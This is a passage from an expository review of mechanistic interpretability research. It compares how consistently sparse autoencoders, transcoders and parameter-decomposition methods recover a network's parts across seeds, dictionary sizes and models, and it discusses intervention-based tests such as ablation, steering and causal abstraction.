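Many of the latents that do not reappear look like good features. Paulo and Belrose describe one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model used the latent's label to predict when it was active and was right 86.5 per cent of the time. The latent matched with it in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have found the first latent.

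On the whole, though, these latents contribute less than stable ones. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of words on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. To allow for this difference, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, and removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Labels for unstable latents also contained the word "substring" more often (39 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents) and "phrase" less often (4 per cent, compared with 32 per cent).

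Some unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same thing. If several features lie in one plane, one SAE might describe the plane with one set of directions and the next SAE with another, as physicists can describe a beam of light with different pairs of polarised waves. The directions would change from seed to seed while the plane stayed the same. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

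In GPT-2, the directions of one run's unstable latents, taken together, also fitted those from other runs well. But they spread over far more dimensions than the two of a plane, by one measure about 60 per cent of those available, compared with 80 per cent for the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they have found one mechanism that could produce unstable latents but have not shown that it produces all of them.

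In the artificial data, the 20 features in the plane had definite directions, because the researchers had chosen them. By looking at inputs on which only one unstable latent was active, they could recover some of these directions, which ordinary SAE training had not found reliably.

### Larger dictionaries on GPT-2

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, they often see feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If every latent in a larger dictionary were a finer version of an old one, the dictionaries would differ only in their level of detail.

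Leask and colleagues showed that this is only part of what happens. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and moved latents from one SAE to another, which they call stitching. If adding a latent from a larger SAE reduces the smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent must supply something that was missing, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace the latents it resembles in the smaller SAE.

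Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by their highest similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, a cutoff of 0.7 separated the helpful latents from the harmful ones fairly well. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the best cutoff was 0.4. A given similarity therefore does not mean quite the same thing in every model, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 may be too strict for some.

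Leask and colleagues found that 657 of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE were novel, meaning that they had no counterpart in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3, and that SAE's error was 3.3 when the phrase occurred, compared with 2.7 on other inputs. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. The team could turn an SAE with 768 latents step by step into one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the others. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, which is one way a dictionary can fail to be canonical.

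They also found signs that the latents in the larger dictionaries were not atomic. Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To see whether such latents could be split into simpler parts, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one of their dictionaries. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four to describe each direction.

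The latent for Albert Einstein split into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for rugby split into entries that included sports, words beginning with R, and Ireland. Many of the meta-SAE's entries also resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. Some of the larger dictionary's latents thus seemed to be combinations of the smaller dictionary's. This is the reverse of what usually happens in particle physics, where a finer description breaks the old particles into smaller ones.

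The evidence for these splits is moderate. On average, the meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so Einstein's direction may include something specific to him that no mixture of scientists, fame and Germany captures. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the labels of the entries used for a latent and asked it to pick that latent's own label from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the four wrong options came from random latents, and the language model could match "scientist, German, famous" to Einstein even if the network did not build his direction from those parts.

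Leask and colleagues concluded that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task.

### Larger dictionaries on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues instead expected, based on their recovery principle, that a larger dictionary would keep the common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. The training data came from 90 million texts.

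A direction counted as persistent if it had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Of the 4,096 directions in a medium-sized dictionary, 73 per cent were persistent for the Gemini model and 69 per cent for Nemotron. Comparing latents by the inputs on which they were active, instead of by their directions, gave 60 per cent for Gemini and 66 per cent for Nemotron. In a dictionary of 32,768 directions, 48 per cent were persistent for Gemini and 39 per cent for Nemotron, a smaller share but a much larger number of directions. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

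The larger dictionaries also did more than divide the texts more finely. Peng and colleagues compared them with *k*-means, which sorts each text into exactly one group. Adding groups to *k*-means made the groups smaller throughout, whereas larger SAEs had about the same number of broad latents and more narrow ones.

In another test, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection of texts and on four parts of it, such as the datasets built from Wikipedia and those that were not. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched from one SAE to another. They repeated the test with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Usually about 1 per cent of these directions matched, and never more than 15 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours SAEs, since small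 changes in the data can rotate principal components with nearly equal variation into each other. But it does show that similar training data do not guarantee that a method will find the same directions each time.

The theory also predicts that broad features lost through splitting should eventually return. Peng and colleagues looked for this in latents that respond to the first letters of a word. The table shows how often the latent for words beginning with "a" was active on words with four different beginnings, at each of three dictionary sizes.

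| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents had replaced the general "a" latent for most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Each mixed the general "a" direction with a more specific one. In the largest dictionary, the general latent reappeared alongside the specific ones. A researcher who stopped at 2,048 latents would have concluded that the broad feature had split permanently.

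But Peng and colleagues had allowed only 32 active latents per input in the small dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in all of them, the dip disappeared, so dictionary size was not the main cause. Feature splitting of this kind may result mostly from allowing too few active latents per input, a limit the analyst chooses.

### How far the findings conflict

On seeds, the studies largely agree. The table gives the share of latents that had a counterpart in another run with the same settings.

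| Study | Activations | Type and size of SAE | Share with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK, 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 | 75% on average |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | ReLU, equal sizes | 94% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | TopK, 512 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | TopK, 4,096 | 87% |
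| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | TopK, 32,768 | 54% |

For TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, agreement is 42 and 54 per cent, and Paulo and Belrose used the stricter test. Agreement falls in both studies as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues did not report a seed test for their largest dictionaries, the ones comparable to the SAE on Llama.

Latents persisted across dictionary sizes almost as often as they matched across seeds. With 32,768 latents on Gemini, 54 per cent had a match in another run of the same size, and 48 per cent had a match in both larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary offers more candidates for a match, which makes the test across sizes a little easier to pass.

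The results on size look contradictory partly because the researchers compared dictionaries in opposite directions. Peng and colleagues asked how much of a small dictionary survives in a large one, while Leask and colleagues asked how much of a large dictionary was already present in a small one. Both results can be right, because the 2,974 persistent directions in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 would make up only about 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. The recovery principle also predicts the novel latents that Leask and colleagues found, since a small dictionary has to leave out the rarer features.

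Leask and colleagues attribute compound latents such as "Einstein" to the sparsity penalty and expect more of them in larger dictionaries, while Peng and colleagues expect them to break up once the SAE has enough latents and may use enough of them at once. The experiments on GPT-2 do not settle the disagreement, because the larger dictionaries had many more latents but used only slightly more per input. The SAE with 768 latents used about 35 per input, and the one with 98,304 used about 44. In the Gemini SAEs, compounds did break up. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, and the largest dictionary had a separate latent for each.

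On language models, however, allowing more active latents reduced agreement between seeds in all three studies that varied the number. On the embedding models, raising it from 32 to 128 in dictionaries of 4,096 latents cut the share of persistent directions from 73 to 59 per cent for Gemini and from 69 to 64 per cent for Nemotron. The setting that brings back the broad "a" latent is therefore not the one that makes a small dictionary most stable.

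The kind of activation may also matter. An embedding summarises a whole text, whereas the other studies used the activations at each word inside a language model. Many unstable latents in GPT-2 respond to word fragments and punctuation, which probably matter less in a summary. Peng and colleagues suggest repeating their tests on the residual stream of a language model. If large dictionaries with enough active latents kept "Einstein" as a compound there, that would be evidence against their theory.

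### Features in separately trained models

Repeating the decomposition on a different model changes much more than repeating it with a different seed. Bricken and colleagues noticed similar features in different models, and later studies have measured the extent to which features recur across models.

Neurons are a poor basis for comparing networks. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of tiny networks from different random starts to compress 64 planted features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair often stored the same features but distributed them differently, so almost no neuron in one had a close counterpart in the other. Comparing SAE latents instead greatly improved the match for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but worsened it for those with 8, perhaps because these had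 stored fewer features in common. It also improved the match in the deeper layers of two image classifiers.

Two language models usually have activations of different lengths, so one model's directions cannot be compared directly with the other's. Peng and colleagues instead looked for latents that were active on the same texts. Between the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, they found about 11,000 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7, or 8 per cent of each dictionary. With a threshold of 0.5, they found 27,000 pairs, or 21 per cent. Some of the shared latents are very specific, such as those for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch.

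*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single SAE, with 32,768 latents, for several language models. Adapters first convert each model's activations into a common format, which the SAE then represents using 32 latents at a time. Given the same input, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. This was also true of OLMo, a model the SAE was not trained on. Some of this agreement may come from the adapters, which are designed to make the models' activations comparable.

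Studies like these compare when latents are active, so they mainly provide evidence about what the models represent, not about which parts represent it. The models also learned from similar texts, and any model that predicts or summarises those texts well would probably represent many of the same topics.

### Agreement that comes from the method

Stable latents reflect something about the trained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had labels that predicted their activity well. Stability is therefore better evidence than a convincing label that a latent describes something the model has learned.

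Researchers have therefore tried to make dictionaries more stable. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure, because in experiments with planted features, agreement rose and fell with the number of features recovered. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents a training method that gave more consistent latents than TopK over three runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the dictionaries from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary one. The further training also made some latents less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

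A method can also raise agreement without finding better parts. Archetypal SAEs, which tie each direction to examples in the data, had seemed unusually stable. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes another way to improve stability, attributes their advantage to starting every run from the same initial values. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs whose makers used the same random seed for all of them. Other researchers had used the collection to match latents between layers. In the seed experiments on Pythia and GPT-2, every run used the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes the dictionaries easier to match.

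Principal component analysis uses no random seed, so it returns the same directions every time it is applied to the same data, but most of them change when the data change. It would therefore look better than any SAE if methods were judged by agreement between seeds.

Changing the data as well would not expose every bias that the runs share. In the experiment by Anders and colleagues, the sparsity penalty led SAEs to the same compound directions almost every time. ReLU SAEs with a penalty of this kind were also the most stable type on GPT-2. Some of that stability could come from the penalty driving every run towards the same compound directions, and training with more seeds would not reveal this effect.

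## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

A latent could appear in every SAE training run and still play no part in the network's computation, because SAE training uses only the activations. The activations depend on both the network and the texts researchers run through it. If texts that mention France often mention wine as well, a "French wine" latent can help reconstruct the activations even if the network processes France and wine separately at every step. Critics of SAEs therefore distinguish features of the activations from features of the model, meaning the units the network computes with.

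Transcoders partly answer this objection. A transcoder learns to produce a layer's output from its input, using only a few of its many latents at a time. It therefore imitates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs activations. But Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that a transcoder usually has many more units than the layer it replaces, so it can produce the right output by a method the layer could not use. They decompose the network's own weights instead.

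### Splitting a weight matrix

Each table of weights in a network is a matrix. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, which means that it reads a single direction and writes to a single direction. For an activation *x*, it computes

(v · x) u

where *v* · *x* measures how far *x* extends along the read direction *v*, and *u* is the write direction. In parameter decomposition, researchers represent each weight matrix as a sum of such simple matrices, called parameter subcomponents.

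A weight matrix, like an activation, can be written as a sum in many ways. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged could be split into one subcomponent that copies the first number and another that copies the second, or into two that copy the input's components along the directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Parameter decomposition chooses between such splits by favouring those in which the network needs only a few subcomponents to produce its output, so the result depends on what later layers do.

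### The removal rule

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It represents each weight matrix *W* as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each *uv*ᵀ is one subcomponent and Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Training keeps Δ small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

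A second network then estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token (a word or word fragment). Its estimate, *g*, should be 1 if the model's output depends on the subcomponent and 0 if the output would be the same without it. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model they decomposed.

Training tests the estimates by weakening the subcomponents. It multiplies each of them by

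m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 always keeps its full strength. One with *g* = 0 may stay, disappear or keep any fraction of its strength, and the model's predictions should hardly change, whatever happens to the other unimportant subcomponents at the same time. Nobody can test every combination, so training uses some random values of *r* and some that an optimiser picks to do as much damage as possible. This worst-case search is the adversarial part of the method.

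The rule is stricter than requiring the output to stay the same when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed at once. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both have to count as important.

The second network could pass these tests by rating every subcomponent as important, so the loss also includes penalties. One grows with the number of subcomponents that matter for an input. Another is slightly higher for a subcomponent that matters on half of all inputs than for two that each matter on a quarter, which encourages training to break up subcomponents that do several jobs. The full loss is

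loss = 0.5 × worst-case error + 0.5 × random error + 0.0002 × importance + 0.0001 × frequency + 10⁷ × size of Δ

The two errors are KL divergences, which are zero when the weakened model makes the same predictions as the original and grow as the predictions diverge.

### Earlier versions on toy networks

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), estimated importance from gradients and required knowing in advance how many parts each input uses. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced rank-one subcomponents and random removal. Its method, SPD, lacked the worst-case search and the frequency penalty.

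They tested SPD on small networks whose workings they mostly knew. One network squeezes five numbers into two and then rebuilds them, using a separate direction for each of the five. With 20 subcomponents available for the first matrix, SPD used five, which matched the five directions almost perfectly, and the other 15 shrank to nearly nothing. They then inserted a matrix that copies the two middle numbers unchanged. SPD split it into two subcomponents, the fewest that can sum to it. A transcoder trained on the same copying step could use more and more latents, each for a narrower range of inputs.

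The right decomposition is not always obvious, even in a toy network. One harder case is a network that approximates 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD and SPD both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the matrix leading out of them into 100 parts, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were nearly always active together, in effect a single block. The researchers had not known which result to expect. They decided that SPD was right because its parts matched the network's computations more closely, and they attributed APD's error to a badly chosen number of parts per input.

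With a higher penalty on importance, SPD also split the block into roughly one subcomponent per function, but with larger errors. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of this splitting disappeared when they stopped the multipliers from falling below zero, so a technical flaw had probably caused it. The 50 subcomponents inside the block also weren't aligned with any particular axes. The network determines the block but not how to divide it, since another 50 subcomponents with the same sum would have done equally well.

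### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back. After training, 9,972 were in use. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 per cent, mattered at any one token.

To check whether these few were enough, the researchers measured how well the model predicted new text with different subcomponents in place. The table also gives the pretraining compute recovered, which is how far into its original training the model predicted equally well.

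| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, but without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The difference in loss is small, but late in training even a small improvement takes a great deal of computation. With only the important subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. The loss also rises steadily as more of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are removed, so they must contribute something. For comparison, when an SAE with 16 million latents replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation, but the two models are too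 different for this to be much of a comparison between the methods.

The gaps are larger in the worst-case tests, which search for the most damaging combination of removals. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Deleting all the model's weight matrices gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential to the model.

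Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition than this, but they argue that it shouldn't have to be completely robust. When circuits share neurons in superposition, the inactive circuits each add a small error, and these errors mostly cancel. A search could remove every subcomponent whose error points one way and keep the rest, which would ruin the output even if the decomposition were good. They have no principled way to say how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which removals a researcher might actually want to make. Which subcomponents count as important therefore depends partly on what the decomposition is for.

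One example shows how much the standard matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. If the remaining subcomponents only have to predict "her" when run alone, six are enough, and they raise the probability to 0.895. They form two plausible pathways, one that carries gender information from "princess" and one that makes a pronoun more likely after "lost". But when an optimiser chooses which other subcomponents to leave in, the probability falls below 0.0005. The stricter removal rule gives a circuit of 150 subcomponents, and even then the worst-case probability is 0.443. The six are a real part of the computation, but they leave out whatever normally suppresses other predictions.

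Many subcomponents have recognisable functions. Some respond to the word "it", others to newlines or to the first character of an emoticon. The researchers changed the write direction of one emoticon subcomponent so that the model tended to complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. A standard fine-tuning method with 947 training examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have subcomponents devoted to them, so the example does not show how easy such edits usually are.

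### More capacity, the same number in use

Dictionary size strongly affects which latents an SAE learns. To see whether the same is true of VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with about 19,000 to 156,000 available subcomponents, which is half to four times the original number. The number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. The earlier figure of 9,972 uses a different threshold. The number needed per token and the prediction accuracy also stayed roughly constant. By contrast, transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

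The removal rule explains why extra capacity goes unused. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the matrix that copies two numbers, every activation lies along one of four directions, at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees. A transcoder can give each direction its own latent and needs only one latent per input. Four subcomponents could be set up the same way, each copying whatever lies along its own direction, with only the matching one marked as important. For the activation (1, 1), the subcomponent at 45 degrees correctly returns (1, 1). But the ones at 0 and 90 degrees return (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the total is (2, 2) if they aren't removed, twice what it should be. The four also add up to twice the original matrix, so Δ would have to subtract the excess, and the rule requires the output to be right without Δ too. Two subcomponents at right angles avoid these problems, although (1, 1) then needs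 both.

The same reasoning counts against a compound such as "blue square". A subcomponent that copied it would respond at half strength to a blue circle and, if left in place, would add some "square" to the activation. In an SAE, the encoder can keep a "blue square" latent at zero for blue circles, and training never measures the effect of activating it there.

Another test suggests that VPD's subcomponents are closer to the network's own computation than transcoder latents are. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the computations of all four neuron layers at once. In one condition, each replacement received the original model's activations, and in the other it received activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. Transcoders trained to match the model's final predictions did well in the condition they had been trained for but did 3 to 20 times as much damage in the other,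 apparently because they had learned to compensate for each other's errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both conditions. The best transcoders still did better than VPD in their own condition, raising the loss by only about 0.2.

### The same number, but different subcomponents

Even if the number of subcomponents stays constant, the subcomponents themselves could change a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD and transcoders with five random seeds each, including cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the output of several layers. They then found the closest match for every part in other runs. The table gives the average cosine similarity of the matches.

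| Method | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| Transcoder, trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained the same way | 0.61 |
| Transcoder, trained to match final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained the same way | 0.35 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

The last figure is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions times the similarity of their write directions, so two values of about 0.5 give about 0.25. Even so, VPD is much less stable than transcoders trained in the usual way.

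Transcoders are about as unstable as VPD when they are trained, like VPD, on final predictions. Stability therefore seems to depend more on what a method has to match than on whether it splits weights or activations. A method that has to match every layer's output has less freedom, but some of the patterns it reproduces may have no effect on the model's predictions. If so, part of the usual transcoder's stability comes from features of the activations rather than features of the model.

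The low similarity also weakens another piece of evidence against splitting. About 57 per cent of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one counterpart in a large one, compared with 2.7 per cent for VPD's subcomponents. But few VPD subcomponents have a close counterpart in another run, so VPD's figure would be low even if some had split.

The toy networks suggest one reason why the subcomponents differ between runs. If several subcomponents form a block, each run can divide the same block differently. Grouping the subcomponents that are used together should then make the runs agree, but when Bushnaq and colleagues did this, the similarity was still only 0.32. They had not tuned the grouping method carefully, so better groups might agree more closely, but for now there is little evidence that the runs share the same blocks.

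The researchers are unsure how much to conclude from these results. They think a network may have "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to how it works, rather than a single correct set of mechanisms. Elsewhere they call components that meet their criteria strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that this requires accepting that "such mechanisms can be said to exist in non-toy networks".

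### What the analyst still chooses

The number of subcomponents in use may not depend on capacity, but it does depend on the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too weak a frequency penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions. In a theoretical network they describe, only one of 64 rank-one circuits is active at a time. The circuits fall into eight groups, and those in the same group can be added together without raising the rank. The weights can therefore be described exactly by either 64 subcomponents or eight combined ones, and the loss favors the 64 only if it includes the frequency penalty.

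The researchers chose the form of this penalty largely by trial and error, and they are not confident that it is the best one. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, so they use rank and frequency as stand-ins. Rank does not always track simplicity. For example, a matrix that rotates a plane has rank two, so it needs at least two subcomponents, even though rotation is naturally described as one operation.

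They also suggest replacing the nearly yes-or-no measure of importance with a graded one. A researcher could then use a short list of subcomponents to account roughly for the model's predictions, and a longer list to account for them more accurately. The decomposition would be openly scale-relative because, as with pions and quarks, what to include would depend on the accuracy required. For any given accuracy, an experiment could show that a list was too short.

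### Attention heads

VPD also divides up attention in an unusual way. Researchers have usually treated an attention layer's heads as its basic parts. Each head calculates how much information to take from each earlier token. Many language models, for example, have a "previous-token head", which attends mostly to the token just before the current one. In the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one head places about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token.

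In VPD's decomposition, this behaviour comes from a pair of subcomponents that span several heads. One is in the matrix that produces queries and the other is in the matrix that produces keys. The model compares a token's query with other tokens' keys to determine how much attention each receives. Each subcomponent matters at more than 96 per cent of tokens. Removing the pair's contribution from the attention calculation made attention to recent tokens collapse in every head that had shown it. The same query subcomponent also combines with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to earlier punctuation, again in most heads. A behaviour can therefore be spread across several heads, each of which may also take part in other behaviours.

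Removing the pair is better evidence for this than finding that the subcomponents have weights in several heads. VPD's subcomponents cover all the heads in a layer by default, so some spread is expected. Some are also spread less widely than others. For example, a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" in "there is" lies mainly in one head, with a smaller share in a second.

Both ways of dividing the layer can be accurate. Each subcomponent can be split exactly at the boundaries between heads, and the pieces within one head add up to that head's weights, apart from Δ. There is also some reason to count heads as real units, because the architecture makes each one calculate its attention separately. In this layer, the heads that attend to recent tokens seem to take mostly different information from them. The shared pair of subcomponents explains why these heads attend to the same places,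 and the division into heads helps explain what each one copies.

### Networks trained with sparse weights

Researchers can also make a network easier to divide during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which training forces most of the weights to be zero. The researchers compared them with ordinary dense models that predict text about equally well. For each of a set of simple tasks, they cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

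*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. The zero weights need no explanation, so together these make up a large share of all the weights. A weight may still contribute differently to several circuits, so describing its role in one circuit may not fully explain it.

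Sparse weights also give the residual stream special axes, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. The residual stream of a dense model usually has no such axes. The researchers chose to make the model sparse, but anyone can confirm which axes are special in the trained model by counting the zeros.

Small circuits in a sparse model do not show that a dense model contains similar ones, since the two may solve the same task differently. To connect them, the researchers trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other. A model that combines layers from both still predicts text well. The sparse layers can therefore replace the dense layers, but like a transcoder, they may compute the right output in a different way.

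## Tests that intervene on the supposed parts

Apart from the removal tests in parameter decomposition, most of the evidence so far comes from observation. Researchers record a network's activations and look for a good description of them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, contrast this with intervention, where researchers change something inside the network and study the effect.

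Interventions provide the strongest argument that researchers discover a network's parts. If they change a supposed part and the network's behaviour changes as predicted, the part seems to be more than a convenient summary of the data. A description that fits recorded activations by luck should fail to predict the effect of a change nobody has tried.

### Hacking's electrons

The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument about physics in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He was convinced that electrons exist because physicists use them as tools. He did not think a successful theory of electrons proved this, since a theory can fit the evidence and still be false. In one of his examples, physicists changed the charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". In another, physicists at Stanford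 built a gun that fired electrons with a preferred direction of spin, and used it to test whether the weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right.

He distinguished between experimenting on something and experimenting with it. The physicists at Stanford used what they knew about electrons to study something else; they were not testing whether electrons exist. By this standard, changing a latent to see what happens is only an experiment on the latent. To experiment with it, researchers would have to rely on it to investigate or control something else.

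Critics have objected that Hacking needs more theory than he admits. David Resnik (1994) argued that Hacking still infers the existence of electrons from the success of a theory, because nobody could describe the gun as firing electrons without a theory of what electrons do. Axel Gelfert (2003) pointed out that physicists also manipulate things that are not particles in their own right, such as holes in semiconductors. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and it moves as neighbouring electrons fill the gap. Engineers control holes as reliably as they control electrons, but a hole is a collective effect of many electrons.

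Even if Hacking's argument is right, it shows only that electrons exist, not that they are elementary. Rutherford used helium nuclei as tools when he fired them at gold foil, and helium nuclei consist of protons and neutrons.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones, carrying 1 if they come to more than 9, and then adding the tens. For 27 + 64, the ones make 11, so the network carries 1 and answers 91. For 18 + 11, the ones make 9, so it carries nothing and answers 29. A researcher suspects that a certain direction in the activations represents the carry.

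One test is ablation, which means removing the supposed part, for example by setting it to zero. If the part carries the 1 when the network adds, as the researcher claims, removing it should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81 and leave the answer to 18 + 11 at 29. Another test is steering, which means setting the part to a chosen value. Switching the carry on during 18 + 11 should change the answer from 29 to 39.

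In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two sums, such as 18 + 11 and 27 + 64, and copies the supposed part's value from one run into the other. If the part represents the carry, copying its value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and copying it the other way should change 29 to 39. This test is more demanding than steering, because the part must already have the right value for each sum. It also uses only values that the network produces, whereas steering may use values that never occur. But the copied value may still combine with the rest of the activation in a way that never occurs in an ordinary run.

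### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can use interchange interventions to test a whole algorithm. According to the theory of causal abstraction, a simple algorithm matches a network if interventions on both have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the condition roughly as

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

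Here *τ* translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and *ω* translates interventions on one into interventions on the other.

They illustrate it with a task used to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The child or animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, which they do if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, then compares the results. In a small network built by hand, one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so both are zero exactly when the first pair matches. Together, these two neurons correspond to the algorithm's first step.

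In trained networks, groups of neurons rarely match an algorithm's steps so neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that no groups of neurons matched the steps in a network trained on this task, but a match appeared after they rotated the axes of a layer. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rotation until interchange interventions produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. The usual score, interchange accuracy, is the share of interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

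### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A perfect score does not rule out other explanations that score just as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) searches for them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

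They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output agrees with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

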